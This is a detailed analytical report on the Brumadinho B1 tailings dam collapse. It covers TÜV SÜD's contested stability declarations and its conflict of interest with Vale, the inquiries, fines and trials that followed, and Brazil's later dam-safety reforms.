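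The size of the change is easier to see as a margin for error in the engineer's estimate of strength. If the real strength along the whole sliding surface is lower than the engineer assumed, the factor of safety falls in proportion. A calculated factor of safety F falls to 1.0 when the real strength is lower than assumed by a fraction of 1 − 1/F.

| Result or criterion | Factor of safety | Shortfall in strength that would bring it to 1.0 |
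|---|---|---|
| Specialist's field data, according to the SEC | 1.04 | 3.8% |
| 2016 audit, according to the SEC | 1.30 | 23.1% |
| Two further firms, according to the SEC | 1.06 | 5.7% |
| TÜV SÜD's 2018 result | 1.09 | 8.3% |
| TÜV SÜD's stated minimum | 1.05 | 4.8% |
| Minimum in Namba's email | 1.30 | 23.1% |

An 8% error in estimating the strength of poorly documented mining waste is not unusual. TÜV SÜD had also used average values for the strength ratio of the saturated tailings, so some of the material was weaker than the calculation assumed. Emerman, a consultant who summarised the audit eleven days after the collapse, concluded that the firm had never claimed that B1 met recognised safety guidelines, only that its factor of safety was greater than one. Few people who relied on the word "stable" could have known that this was all it meant.

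If the SEC's account of 2016 is correct, the auditor that year assumed stronger tailings, which allowed the dam to meet the usual minimum. In 2018, TÜV SÜD kept the low result and lowered the minimum instead. Vale's committee, speaking generally, found that certifiers had used higher strengths or lower minimums than recommended, with questionable technical justifications, to issue stability declarations.

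### The "As Is" contract

Parts of B1 had no reliable design documents, so Vale needed an engineering firm to reconstruct the design of the dam as it then stood, which was called the "As Is" project. According to the SEC's complaint, the contract was worth more than $2.1 million, almost five times as much as TÜV SÜD's contract for the safety review, and Vale and TÜV SÜD were negotiating it in the same weeks that TÜV SÜD was deciding whether to certify the dam as stable.

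In the model G > p × L, G is the profit on business that a certifier would lose by refusing to sign, so it includes profit from the "As Is" contract. Profit is less than revenue, but the proportions still matter, because a rule that the fee for the safety review could not depend on its result would have applied to less than a fifth of the money at stake.

TÜV SÜD's staff recognised the connection, and one of their emails, which the comptroller cites, used the English words "black mail" for the way Vale could use the other contract. TÜV SÜD replied that the "As Is" contract was independent of the declarations and that the parties had signed it before the firm declared the dam stable. This does not rule out pressure, because the declaration is dated 13 June and a contract signed shortly before then could still have been unsigned in mid-May, when Namba was writing that his firm could not sign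 the declaration. Vale could also offer or withhold work after June.

The "As Is" contract was large for TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit, which had made a loss in 2017. At the mid-2018 exchange rate of about 3.7 reais to the dollar, it was worth about a fifth of the unit's 2019 revenue of R$36.4 million after sales taxes, though the work may have extended over more than one year. TÜV SÜD had entered Brazil in 2013 by buying a São Paulo engineering consultancy, and mining offered it a way into a lucrative market. The BBC reported that the firm's contracts with Vale at and around the site were worth €4 million. One of these, signed in December 2017, was to assess liquefaction at B1 and suggest solutions, so the firm was helping Vale to address the problem that it later had to judge.

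Vale argued that there was no conflict because having one firm gather all the information about a dam is good engineering practice, and because its expert panel had recommended such a system. This argument has some merit, since Samarco had lost continuity at Fundão when it changed consultants. But a firm can know a dam thoroughly without being the external auditor that certifies it. Gerd Poppinga, Vale's former director for iron ore, told a Senate inquiry that auditing the dams while doing other work for the company could be a conflict of interest, and that rules should prevent it.

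Vale also argued that a self-interested TÜV SÜD would have refused to sign, because closing the dam would have created more engineering work. That would be true if TÜV SÜD could count on getting the work. But Vale would have chosen who got it, and a firm whose refusal had just shut one of Vale's mines would not have been an obvious choice.

### The declarations and what they left out

TÜV SÜD signed the first declaration on 13 June 2018 as part of a broad safety review that Brazilian rules required every three years. It signed the second on 26 September, after a regular inspection in July. In May, before signing the first, TÜV SÜD had asked Vale for material to support its signature. Vale's investigation committee found that this material consisted of commitments to future improvements, which did not improve the dam's condition at the time. BBC reported that the certification also came with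 conditions, such as having no explosions around the site, which is a demanding requirement at a mine.

The firm's August 2018 audit report described a badly maintained dam. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage pipes and trampled some of the surface channels. Workers had installed some siphons upside down. Many of these defects had appeared in earlier audits, but Vale had not corrected them. The instruments were also unreliable. Some piezometers showed water above the surface of the ground, and none of the inclinometers, which measure movement inside a dam, had been installed correctly. Emerman notes that the stability analysis depended on the piezometer data, although the auditors had found many inconsistencies in those readings that they could not resolve.

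TÜV SÜD made 17 safety recommendations and later cited them as proof of its diligence. The comptroller argued instead that if the dam needed so much work and TÜV SÜD could not make Vale do it, TÜV SÜD should have withheld the declaration until the work was finished. Vale, like Samarco at Fundão before it, had less reason to do the work once it had the signed declaration, and TÜV SÜD itself complained that Vale had ignored many of the recommendations.

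Vale also kept information from the regulator. On 11 June 2018, two days before the first declaration, a crew was drilling a long horizontal drain, the fifteenth of its kind, into B1 to lower the water level. The water pressure fractured the tailings, and muddy water began to flow from the dam. Workers stacked sandbags through the night. Cristina Malheiros, one of the Vale engineers responsible for B1, asked a colleague to pray and wrote that the water was running over the sandbags. Vale scored the seepage as a 6 in its internal system but sent the mining regulator a score of 0, which meant there was nothing to report.

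Consultants hired by Vale concluded that the incident had done no lasting damage, and the comptroller accepted that the evidence pointed that way. It objected that the regulator never had the chance to decide for itself. One of the consultants, Abrão, had partly designed the dam whose damage he was assessing. TÜV SÜD did not mention the incident in its September declaration either, although that was the first declaration to follow a post-incident inspection.

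The declarations mattered to people who never saw the calculations. Brazil's mining regulator took them into account when it ranked dams for inspection. Vale argued that a negative declaration was only one of 21 items in the ranking, but a favourable one could still make an inspection less likely. In the model, a false certificate can therefore lower p, the chance that someone will discover it. According to the SEC, Vale also assured investors in its public reports that all its dams had certificates of stability and that it followed the "strictest international practices". During the period of the alleged deception, the company raised more than $1 billion in American debt markets.

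The expert panel visited B1 and heard presentations on liquefaction and on plans to dismantle the dam. In its slides, the panel warned that the factor of safety at peak undrained strength was barely adequate. Vale later described this as approval of TÜV SÜD's work. Olson remembered that TÜV SÜD was preparing options for dismantling the dam because the factor of safety was so low. On 9 November 2018 a TÜV SÜD employee wrote in an internal email, "This dam has a liquefaction problem," but the September declaration remained in force.

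### The collapse

B1 failed suddenly at about 12.28 pm on 25 January 2019. In *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) used camera footage of the collapse to study how it developed. (The panel's chair, Peter Robertson, is not the Andrew Robertson who audited Fundão.) The tailings had liquefied without an earthquake. According to Mongabay's *Scientists now know how the Brumadinho dam disaster happened* (2024), around 10 million cubic metres of waste poured out and destroyed nearby settlements and a railway bridge before reaching the Paraopeba River. The warning sirens did not sound, and workers had just sat down to lunch in the mine's canteen below the dam.

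The flow killed 270 people according to the SEC, or 272 according to Mongabay. Victims' families use the higher number, which includes the unborn children of two women who died. Reports from the first months are less exact because searchers were still looking for bodies.

The comptroller chose not to decide whether the declarations contributed to the collapse. It argued that they were fraudulent whether or not B1 ever failed. TÜV SÜD argued that a negative declaration would have closed the dam but would not have required an evacuation downstream. Namba, however, had expected that refusing to declare the dam stable would stop all work at the mine. A refusal in June might therefore have kept many workers away from the canteen seven months later, even if nothing could have saved the dam. The number of lives saved would have depended on how long the stoppage lasted and who was still on site.

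After the collapse, TÜV SÜD reconsidered its other work for Vale. In March 2019 it wrote that its experts could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

### The owner's levers

Vale owned the dam and bought the audits, which gave it six separate ways to influence the result without bribing anyone or forging a signature. The evidence for some is stronger than for others.

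- Selection: Vale chose who audited B1 and when to change firms. Nobody disputes this, only the reasons for its choices.
- Bundled contracts: Vale could reward or punish an auditor through other work, such as the "As Is" project. The certifier's emails show that its staff understood this, although TÜV SÜD denies that it affected the declarations.
- Control of information: the regulator did not learn of the drilling incident until after the collapse, a fact established by its own records. That Vale also withheld contrary studies from the second auditor is an allegation by the SEC.
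- Edits to drafts: by the SEC's account, Vale had the second auditor remove a recommendation before other readers could see it. An honest finding can disappear in this way without any change to the calculations.
- Choice of criterion: the Brazilian standard set no undrained minimum, which left the number open to pressure. The comptroller concluded that TÜV SÜD gave in and invented a technical justification for 1.05.
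- Replacement of dissenters: the SEC alleges that Vale removed a firm that would not revise its result. The firms that remained could see what had happened, and Wedekin's email suggests that at least one of their employees expected it to happen again.

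## What inquiries and courts concluded about the Brumadinho certifier

Vale, which had also paid the certifier, paid for two of the main inquiries into the collapse of B1. Its lawyers hired the technical panel led by Peter Robertson, and its board set up the investigation committee. Public money funded the inquiries by Brazil's Congress and the federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU).

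| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Task and evidence | Finding on the certifier's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical panel, 2019 | Vale's lawyers | The physical cause, from engineering data and camera footage | None, because this was outside its task |
| Senate inquiry, 2019 | Congress | Responsibility for the collapse, including testimony from Vale's managers | A former Vale director conceded that auditing dams while doing other work for Vale could be a conflict |
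| Vale's investigation committee, 2020 | Vale's board | Causes and management failings, from company records | Vale's engineers and its certifiers pursued declarations whatever the dam's real condition |
| Proceedings against TÜV SÜD and Vale, from 2020 | CGU | Whether the companies had obstructed the mining regulator, from police files, seized emails, the companies' defences and the committee's report | TÜV SÜD gave in to pressure from Vale |

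The state assembly of Minas Gerais and the Chamber of Deputies also held inquiries. Both, like the Senate, found signs of manipulation in the stability declaration, according to the news site Itabira Online.

Vale's committee, which the company paid for, found that Vale's engineers had grown used to a high water level and low factors of safety at B1, until neither seemed urgent. It also found that they had given the board and the executives a mostly positive picture, stressing that the dams had their declarations. The criticism of the engineers is credible because a committee working for Vale had little reason to invent it. The finding about the board deserves more caution because it favours the people who appointed the committee.

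CGU quotes this committee at length, so part of the state's case against TÜV SÜD relies on work that Vale funded. The emails that police seized are better evidence because the people who wrote them were not writing for an inquiry.

Most of the other accounts come from parties to a dispute. TÜV SÜD's version comes from its pleadings and a legal opinion it obtained from the jurist Miguel Reale Júnior. The SEC and the Brazilian prosecutors made accusations that they would have to prove. CGU's officials brought the charges, judged the defence and recommended the penalties, and its minister made the decision.

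### An anti-corruption case without a bribe

CGU accused TÜV SÜD of obstructing the mining regulator by filing two false declarations, and of helping Vale to do the same. It relied on a 2013 law that makes companies liable for harmful acts against the public administration. The law is known in Brazil as the Anti-Corruption Law, but CGU did not accuse the firm of paying bribes.

TÜV SÜD objected that the law required an act of corruption. CGU replied that the firm was relying on the law's nickname to interpret it, and that the minister who headed CGU when Congress passed the law had preferred "Clean Company Law". In a legal opinion for CGU, the federal attorney-general's office (AGU, 2023) argued that a company commits the offence by interfering with an inspection, whether or not it succeeds. AGU also wanted to reserve such cases for serious harm, so that officials would not have to open one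 whenever somebody obstructed a traffic fine.

TÜV SÜD also argued that the regulator had a duty to inspect B1 whatever the auditor declared. CGU answered that, by that reasoning, a false tax return would never be fraud, because the tax authority always has a duty to check. The firm's better argument was that no authority would have ordered more than its auditors had already recommended (CGU, *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024/CGIST-ACESSO RESTRITO/DIREP/SIPRI*, 2024). State prosecutors did open an inquiry into the dam in October 2018, soon after the second declaration. AGU's lawyers claimed only that, without the declaration, the regulator might "perhaps" have found a problem that the state environmental agency had missed.

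### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD was right that no Brazilian rule fixed a minimum of 1.3 for undrained strength. It also said that the factor of safety for drained conditions, 1.6, exceeded the required 1.5, and that it had no reason to expect a sudden change that would trap water in the tailings. The remaining question for CGU was whether the engineers had made an honest mistake or had known that their criterion was inadequate. CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2894/2022/COREP1* (2022) records that TÜV SÜD had earlier described 1.3 as the established value in international engineering, in a technical note written with Potamos. That makes it difficult to present 1.3 as merely an internal target of Vale's.

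CGU overstated its case when it wrote that regulators all over the world use 1.3. The same report also gives a range of 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the dam and the conditions. But even the lowest figure in that range is above 1.09.

TÜV SÜD also presented its result of 1.09 as proof of its rigour. It argued that if it had wanted to deceive anyone, it could have reused the previous auditors' strength values and reported more than 1.3. Vale made a similar argument. The argument counts against the idea that TÜV SÜD was willing to falsify anything, but reusing the old values would have contradicted the calculations the firm had just made with Potamos. CGU also observed that an unusually low result should have made a careful auditor more cautious about signing. Instead, TÜV SÜD relied on the legal minimum when it chose the pass mark, even though it claimed the highest professional standards for its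 calculation.

Both companies pointed out that Vale's expert panel had known about the 1.09 factor of safety without raising an alarm. The state prosecutors cite the panel's July 2018 report, in which it noted that the auditors had issued declarations even though the undrained analyses gave lower factors of safety. The panel had evidently noticed the discrepancy, but that does not mean it approved the declarations.

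On the conflict of interest, TÜV SÜD said that its audit and consulting departments were independent, and that such overlaps are common in a field with few specialists. CGU answered mainly with articles about financial auditors who also sell consulting, which are not evidence about this firm. The "black mail" email is more persuasive, because separate departments offer little protection when people in one know what the other could lose.

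The firm next argued that it had gained nothing improper, since Vale paid it market rates and had agreed the larger "As Is" contract before the declarations. CGU identified the benefit as a good relationship with Vale and a better chance of future work, which a firm can still lose after signing one contract, so it did not need to settle the order of events. This answer is reasonable, but CGU could not put a figure on this benefit, and that later affected the fine.

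TÜV SÜD said that enforcing the 17 safety recommendations was up to the authorities, not the auditor. That is true, but the firm contradicted itself about what it had certified. It insisted that a declaration describes a dam only at the moment of issue, yet it defended this one partly by citing improvements that Vale had promised to make later. CGU called this reliance on future work an unconscious admission that B1 did not qualify in 2018.

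Finally, TÜV SÜD argued that the mining regulations would not have required an evacuation after a negative declaration, that only Vale could have declared an emergency, and that any work to prevent the collapse would have taken too long. CGU did not address the effects of the declarations, but AGU (2022) had done so in an earlier opinion. Its lawyers wrote that a negative declaration would have closed the dam immediately and created an emergency that triggered the dam's emergency action plan, even though the dam was inactive. This contradicts TÜV SÜD's account of the regulations, but it does not establish that Vale would have evacuated the canteen or the houses downstream.

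### How R$22.8 million became R$18,210

The R$22.7 million that the press reported as a fine on TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit was the total of two proposed fines on two companies. TÜV SÜD Industrie Service, a German company in the group, was to pay nearly all of it.

| Stage | Brazilian unit | German company |
|---|---|---|
| CGU panel's proposal, August 2021 | R$364,210.30 | R$22,394,700.00 |
| CGU's internal review, August 2022 | R$182,105.14 | R$20,452,950.00 |
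| AGU's opinion, late 2022 | R$179,371.44 | none |
| Minister's decision, November 2023 | R$18,210.51 | none |

CGU had trouble deciding which German company to charge. It began with the group's holding company, TÜV SÜD AG, because that company had set aside money in its accounts for the disaster. CGU then decided that setting aside the money was not evidence of wrongdoing, and replaced the holding company with TÜV SÜD Industrie Service, which employed an executive named Chris-Peter Maier. The company's registered representative in Brazil said he had no authority to accept the charges, and staff in Germany insisted on formal international legal assistance. The company never filed a defence, and CGU continued the case without it.

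The case against the German company depended on Maier. The Brazilian engineers had written that they should consult "the Corporation" before deciding on B1, and CGU's panel took this to mean Maier. Investigators also obtained a WhatsApp conversation about a meeting on 17 May 2018. By the investigators' account, Makoto Namba and a colleague briefed Maier on B1 at that meeting, including its safety factor of 1.09. TÜV SÜD replied that Maier gave only financial and corporate advice and had no expertise in dams. The panel did not believe that engineers would delay a decision about a particular dam to hear from a business adviser.

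AGU thought the evidence against the German company was too weak. Employees had mentioned Maier, but the file contained no message written by him and no proof that he had approved the declaration. AGU's lawyers recommended dropping the company, and the minister did so. The lawyers still considered the Brazilian unit liable.

The unit's fine then shrank for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The tax authority corrected its 2019 revenue to R$18.2 million, exactly half the figure it had first supplied. On that figure, the "As Is" contract was worth about 43% of the unit's revenue that year, not a fifth. The officials added 1% of revenue because the false declarations had stood for about seven months, then subtracted 1.5% under a rule that rewards companies for repaying damage they caused. TÜV SÜD had not claimed to have repaid anything, but AGU applied the reduction because CGU had given it to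 Vale, on the ground that nobody could measure the damage done by the declarations themselves.

The result was below zero, so the legal minimum of 0.1% of revenue applied. AGU's lawyers had at first miscalculated the reduction, and TÜV SÜD pointed out the mistake. CGU's *Despacho DIREP* sets out the corrected calculation, which cut the fine by a further 90%, to R$18,210.51 (less than $4,000 at the time).

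The minister also ordered the unit to publicise the decision in a newspaper, at its premises and on its website. TÜV SÜD called this unnecessary, partly because the unit had stopped offering engineering consultancy. On 8 December 2023 it asked the minister to reconsider, which suspended both penalties. In November 2024 a CGU auditor found nothing new in the request and recommended that the minister reject it.

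### Penalties and settlements for Vale

In August 2022 CGU fined Vale R$86,282,265.68. Vale told investors that CGU had found no corruption and no involvement by senior management, and had applied the lowest fine the law allowed. Both companies therefore received the minimum rate, and their fines differed only because of the companies' size.

Vale asked CGU to reconsider, pointing out that it had reported water emerging in a drainage channel and a local repair to the regulator on one of its June 2018 inspection forms. The form did not mention the drilling accident that had caused the water to emerge. CGU rejected Vale's argument because the company had still not reported its internal score for the incident.

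Vale and CGU also disagreed about the piezometers. In January 2019, some piezometers that Vale was automating showed emergency water levels. Vale said that a contractor had sent it these readings on 23 January and that a field check the next day had traced them to an electronic error. The dam collapsed on 25 January. CGU accepted that the readings were wrong but held that Vale should have reported them because the anomalies had lasted for more than a month.

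Vale then went to court. The Superior Court of Justice unanimously upheld the fine and the use of the Anti-Corruption Law, Brasil de Fato reported. The ruling supports CGU's broad reading of the law, which also matters to TÜV SÜD, but it does not settle whether 1.05 was a defensible engineering criterion.

In the United States, Vale settled the SEC's case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, including a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest. The SEC had accused Vale of misleading investors, so it did not have to prove that the certificates had contributed to anyone's death. The SEC did not sue TÜV SÜD.

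These sums are small compared with the cost of the collapse. In February 2021 Vale agreed with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors to fund or carry out reparations worth R$37.7 billion. That agreement covers the damage done by the mud, and Vale would have faced such costs even if its auditor had made an honest mistake.

### The trials in Brazil and Germany

In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. AGU quotes the prosecutors as alleging that Vale wanted to keep its mines running without the bad publicity of negative declarations, and that TÜV SÜD wanted a larger share of Vale's certification and consulting work. The prosecutors also argue that false certificates did harm beyond B1, because they diverted inspectors to dams that may have been safer.

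After a long dispute over which court should hear the case, it was transferred to the federal courts. Hearings began in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027. They may not produce a verdict, because in Brazilian homicide cases a judge first hears the evidence and then decides whether to send the defendants to a jury. Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive when the dam collapsed, is again a defendant because a higher court reversed an appeal court's 2024 decision to remove him from the case. A criminal court must now consider how much Vale's engineers told their superiors, the subject on which the company's own committee had the greatest conflict of interest.

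The municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of victims have sued TÜV SÜD for damages in Munich, where the group has its headquarters. Munich prosecutors have also investigated the group, following a complaint that relatives and two German organisations filed in October 2019. AGU's opinion on Maier does not bind a German court, and German prosecutors can search company offices, which CGU had no power to do. But anyone seeking to hold the German side responsible still has to show what it knew about B1 and what it decided.

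### Liability as a deterrent

Certifiers have little reason to fear a fine of R$18,210. The "As Is" contract was worth roughly R$7.8 million at the 2018 exchange rate. If the Brazilian unit had expected a profit of only 1% on it, or R$78,000, it would have expected to make more than four times the fine. In the model G > p × L, with the fine as L, signing would have been profitable even if the firm had been certain of being caught.

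The fine is only part of L, the certifier's total loss. TÜV SÜD has also faced years of legal costs, the claim in Munich and damage to its reputation, and its holding company expected the disaster to cost it money. The accused engineers could go to prison, which may deter an individual more than any fine on an employer. But in June 2018 these losses were uncertain and distant. CGU's minister took more than five years to impose the fine, and the last scheduled criminal hearing falls almost nine years after the first declaration. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss nine years away counts for about 42% of its value.

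Using a subsidiary limited the loss much more than the delay did. The Anti-Corruption Law caps fines at 20% of revenue, so CGU could have fined the Brazilian unit at most about R$3.6 million, less than half the value of the "As Is" contract. CGU calculated a ceiling of R$298.6 million for the German company. The unit worked under the TÜV name, which gave its certificates much of their authority. AGU dropped the German company for lack of evidence and did not hold that a foreign parent is immune. Still, a group can let a small local firm use its brand and avoid such fines if no record shows that headquarters took part in the decision.

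By law, a fine should also be no less than the company's gain, where officials can estimate it. CGU considered the value of Vale's goodwill almost impossible to estimate and left it out. An estimate of the profit on the "As Is" contract would have been imperfect, but it could have supported a far larger fine.

CGU and the SEC obtained results because they could treat a false statement as an offence in itself. The remaining obstacle in the homicide and damages cases, where the consequences are far heavier, is linking the certificate to the deaths. A refusal by TÜV SÜD to certify the dam would have saved lives only if Vale had then stopped work, moved people or accepted the regulator's orders, and TÜV SÜD can argue that somebody else would have made each of those decisions.

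## How mining rules changed after the two collapses

Brazil rewrote its dam-safety rules after Mariana and again after Brumadinho. The first reforms required more audits. The later ones banned upstream dams, set minimum factors of safety and raised fines. After both rounds of reform, the mining company still selects and pays the auditor who signs a dam's stability declaration.

### After Mariana: more frequent audits

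In 2016 Minas Gerais ordered extraordinary audits of upstream dams, in addition to the regular ones. *Inventário de Barragens 2016*, by the state's environmental foundation, Feam, has a separate chapter on the resulting declarations. B1 was an upstream dam, and the SEC alleges that a 2016 audit overstated the strength of its tailings.

Auditors in the state could already refuse to certify a dam as stable. Feam's *Inventário de Barragens 2017* lists dams whose stability was "not guaranteed" and others for which the auditor reached no conclusion because data or documents were missing.

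In December 2016, the federal regulator at the time, the Departamento Nacional de Produção Mineral (DNPM), proposed two inspections a year instead of one, according to Por Dentro de Minas' *Autarquia federal quer aumentar fiscalização em barragens de mineração* (2016). Owners would be able to carry out the March inspection themselves. In September they would have to use outside firms whose staff had at least five years' experience.

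Ordinance 70.389 followed in May 2017 (DNPM, 2017). It set the frequency and content of regular inspections and broader periodic reviews, and the qualifications of the teams responsible. It also created an electronic system for owners to file their stability declarations.

TÜV SÜD issued two declarations for B1 under this system, one in June 2018 after a periodic review and one in September after a regular inspection. Repeated audits are a strong safeguard only if they are independent of one another, and B1's were not. Vale chose the auditors, supplied their data, and bought both 2018 declarations from the same firm, which had little reason to contradict itself after three months.

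More audits also gave owners more contracts to award or withhold, which increased G, the profit a certifier risks by refusing to sign. The experience requirement improved competence, but incompetence was not the main problem at B1, where TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a low factor of safety and still declared the dam stable. Electronic filing affected only one of the owner's six levers, the control of information, and only weakly, since Vale could still under-report the June 2018 seepage at B1.

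### The ban on upstream dams

A month after B1 collapsed, Minas Gerais passed Law 23.291, known as "Mar de Lama Nunca Mais" ("Sea of Mud Never Again"). The law began as a citizen-initiated bill after the Mariana collapse. The governor promised to rid the state of upstream dams within three years, Agência Minas reported.

In September 2020, federal Law 14.066 amended the dam-safety statute, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 12.334, de 20 de setembro de 2010* (2010), to ban building or raising mining dams by the upstream method nationwide. Owners had until 25 February 2022 to remove existing upstream dams. The National Mining Agency (ANM), which had replaced DNPM, could extend the deadline for a particular dam if removing it in time was technically impossible and the environmental licensing authority agreed.

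A ban avoids the problem of auditors being paid by their clients, because an owner cannot shop for a favourable opinion on a method that the law prohibits. However, the ban has worked slowly. A chart in ANM's *Report Trimestral Janeiro 2026* (2026) shows 65 upstream dams in November 2021, 61 in the month of the legal deadline and 45 in January 2026, a net fall of 31% in just over four years.

Most of the dams were in Minas Gerais, which had 54 when it regulated their removal in 2021, according to Agência Minas. By April 2024 there were 38, all in the process of removal, Itabira Online reported. Ibram, the mining industry's association, put the total cost at more than R$30 billion and expected about 90% of upstream dams to be gone by 2027.

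Some of the delay is prudent, because digging into a weak dam can make it fail. If the factor of safety is too low, the owner has to stabilise the dam or build a barrier downstream before starting removal. Owners must usually monitor the site for at least two years after the works, according to *Resolução 130/2023*, a summary by the law firm Azevedo Sette. Some of the 45 dams may therefore be further along than the count suggests, but they still need auditors to judge their stability until removal is complete.

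### Minimum factors of safety

The auditors of both Fundão and B1 benefited from a Brazilian standard that let the engineer choose the minimum factor of safety for undrained conditions. In Resolution 13 of August 2019, ANM (2019) ordered the immediate closure of any dam whose factor of safety, drained or undrained, fell below the required minimum. It also required engineers to take their strength values from up-to-date, representative tests on the dam's own material.

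The newest rules are in Resolution 220 of October 2025 (ANM, 2025). Most of it takes effect on 2 August 2027, when it will replace the consolidated rules in Resolution 95 (ANM, 2022). The new resolution ties specific factors of safety to specific actions. The most urgent actions concern the "self-rescue zone", the area below a dam that a flood would reach before the authorities could help. The zone extends as far as the flood would travel in 30 minutes, or 10 kilometres if that is further.

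| Strength assumed | "Alert": the owner must act immediately | "Critical": the owner must arrange the evacuation of the self-rescue zone |
|---|---|---|
| Drained | 1.3 to just under 1.5 | Below 1.3 |
| Peak undrained | 1.2 to just under 1.3, or to just under 1.5 if a community lives in the zone | Below 1.2 |
| Residual | Below 1.1 | Below 1.0, if the peak undrained figure is exactly 1.2 |

Under the resolution, TÜV SÜD's result of 1.09 for B1 would have fallen in the critical range, and Vale would have had to work with civil defence to evacuate people below the dam instead of receiving a declaration of stability. The resolution also bans canteens, changing rooms and offices from the self-rescue zone and allows only workers essential to the dam to stay there. Many of the people who died at Brumadinho were in places this rule would have emptied.

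VogBR's last drained factor of safety for Fundão, 1.68, would still be high enough. But engineers will also have to check for material that can lose its strength abruptly, and a dam that contains such material must have a factor of safety of at least 1.1 at residual strength. Antonio Gens, the claimants' expert in London, calculated 0.38 for Fundão. Owners of existing dams below 1.1 will have until August 2029 to reinforce them. Engineers may omit a required analysis only if they give a technical justification.

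These rules remove most of the owner's influence over which criterion applies. An auditor could no longer pass a dam with a low result by lowering the minimum, as TÜV SÜD did in 2018. But an auditor could still raise the result by assuming stronger tailings, which the SEC alleges happened in 2016. Raising the assumed strength by 19% along the whole sliding surface would raise B1's factor of safety from 1.09 to 1.3. An increase of just over 10% would be enough to move the factor out of the critical range.

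ANM requires engineers to disclose where their strength values come from, so a later reviewer could find an optimistic choice. Under the resolution, the dam's designer still decides which tests are representative. Fixed thresholds also give the owner more reason to want a slightly higher result, since a peak undrained safety factor of 1.19 would require an evacuation and one of 1.21 would not.

### Who may audit and who must sign

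Under Resolution 220, a dam with homes or permanent workplaces in its flood path needs an inspection report and a stability declaration every March and September. Other dams covered by the national safety policy need them only in September. The owner must hire outside consultants to prepare the September reports, as DNPM proposed in 2016, and to carry out the periodic reviews, which are due every three, five or seven years depending on how much damage a failure could do.

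The resolution requires the team that carries out a periodic review to be different from the teams that prepare the inspection reports immediately before and after it, and the teams must have no commercial, financial or employment ties to one another. This would have prevented TÜV SÜD from signing both of B1's declarations in 2018, and a second firm would have had to consider the result of 1.09 in September. Vale would still have chosen that firm, however, and because the resolution does not limit how many years an auditor may work for the same owner, an owner can alternate between two compliant firms indefinitely.

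Owners of the dams that could do the most harm must also appoint an outside "engineer of record", who assesses the dam continuously and reviews new designs and works. This addresses the loss of continuity that Andrew Robertson criticised at Fundão. The engineer of record cannot be the author of the latest periodic review, but may prepare the regular inspection report and its stability declaration. The same engineer can therefore work for the owner all year, approve works on the dam and certify its stability. Accountants would call the ongoing relationship a familiarity threat and the certification of works the engineer approved a self-review threat.

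The resolution does not stop an auditor from selling other services to the owner, so owners can still use the prospect of other contracts to influence an auditor. Their leverage may even have grown, because older dams without construction records must have an "As Is" design, the kind of work that Vale was negotiating with TÜV SÜD in 2018.

ANM has done more to limit the owner's control of information. Owners must report the condition of each dam every two weeks, report serious anomalies within 24 hours and, on request, connect their automated instruments to ANM's alert system. ANM can order new stability analyses at any time. In Minas Gerais, the 2019 law also requires the state to publish the results of dam audits every year, according to Feam's *Inventário de Barragens 2023*. These requirements do not guarantee that the auditor sees every study the owner has.

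Auditors must now attach deadlines to their recommendations, and owners must meet them. This responds to a failing at both dams, where owners postponed repairs after obtaining their declarations. However, an owner can change or cancel a recommendation if a qualified engineer gives a written technical justification. That engineer may belong to the dam's safety team, which can be made up of the owner's employees. The resolution also does not require an owner to tell ANM why it has replaced an auditor.

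The auditor and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign the stability declaration. An executive who has signed it can hardly deny knowing about it, but the signature does not prove they knew about the disputes over the underlying calculation.

Law 14.066 also gives outsiders some influence by requiring regulators to create an accreditation system for the people and firms that certify dams. Resolution 220 sets qualifications for auditors but does not create such a system. Minas Gerais uses accredited auditors for its state audits, according to Agência Minas' *Fundação Estadual do Meio Ambiente atualiza Termos de Referência*. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but it does not stop an owner from choosing the most lenient accredited firm.

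State prosecutors in Minas Gerais have gone further and brought independent auditors to their inspections of the upstream dams under removal. These auditors have also followed regular technical meetings where Vale updates state officials on its dams, Itabira Online reported. They give the prosecutors a second opinion, but the declaration filed with ANM still comes from the owner's side.

The 2020 law also requires independent experts to investigate the cause of a collapse, at the owner's expense and in coordination with the regulator. At Brumadinho, Vale's lawyers had hired the technical panel that investigated the collapse.

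### Penalties

Before 2020, most of ANM's fines were R$3,554.82, according to the law firm Demarest's *A Lei 14.066/2020 e suas mudanças na dinâmica das obrigações aplicáveis* (2020). Brazil's electricity regulator could already fine companies 2% of their annual revenue. Law 14.066 set mining fines at R$2,000 to R$1 billion, so the maximum is about 280,000 times the old standard fine. Authorities can also impose daily fines, suspend operations or cancel a mining title.

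These penalties apply to the owner, because the law defines an offence as a breach of the owner's obligations, which include not submitting false or misleading reports. An auditor who signs a false declaration can still face criminal charges, professional discipline or penalties under the Anti-Corruption Law, under which TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit was fined R$18,210. In the model G > p × L, the dam-safety law therefore made false filings much riskier for owners but did not directly increase L for certifiers.

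The rules also still give owners a strong reason to want a favourable declaration. If an owner files no declaration, or one that does not confirm the dam's stability, ANM embargoes the dam, which stops everything except safety work and maintenance. The embargo protects people downstream, but it is expensive for the owner.

Heavy fines deter offences only if ANM's inspectors are likely to detect them. In its management report for 2025, ANM (2026) wrote that safe mining requires a regulator with "adequate means to fulfil its mission". Any agency has an interest in asking for more money, so this is weak evidence that ANM lacks resources.

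Some of the new obligations have also taken years to implement. The 2019 Minas Gerais law requires owners to provide a financial guarantee for their dams, but the state did not set the rules for calculating it until December 2023. By June 2024 it was revising them, according to Itabira Online's *Minas revê regras da caução ambiental de barragens criadas há 6 meses* (2024).

### Why more dams failed to get a declaration

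On 1 April 2019, nine weeks after B1 collapsed, ANM closed 56 dams because of problems with their stability declarations. Brasil de Fato reported that 17 had stability problems and 39 lacked documents. Later figures come from Minera Brasil (2023), an ANM report on the September 2025 round, and ANM's *Relatório Sintético Campanha de Entrega DCE Março 2026* (2026).

| Filing round | Dams required to file | Declared stable | Stability not confirmed | No declaration filed |
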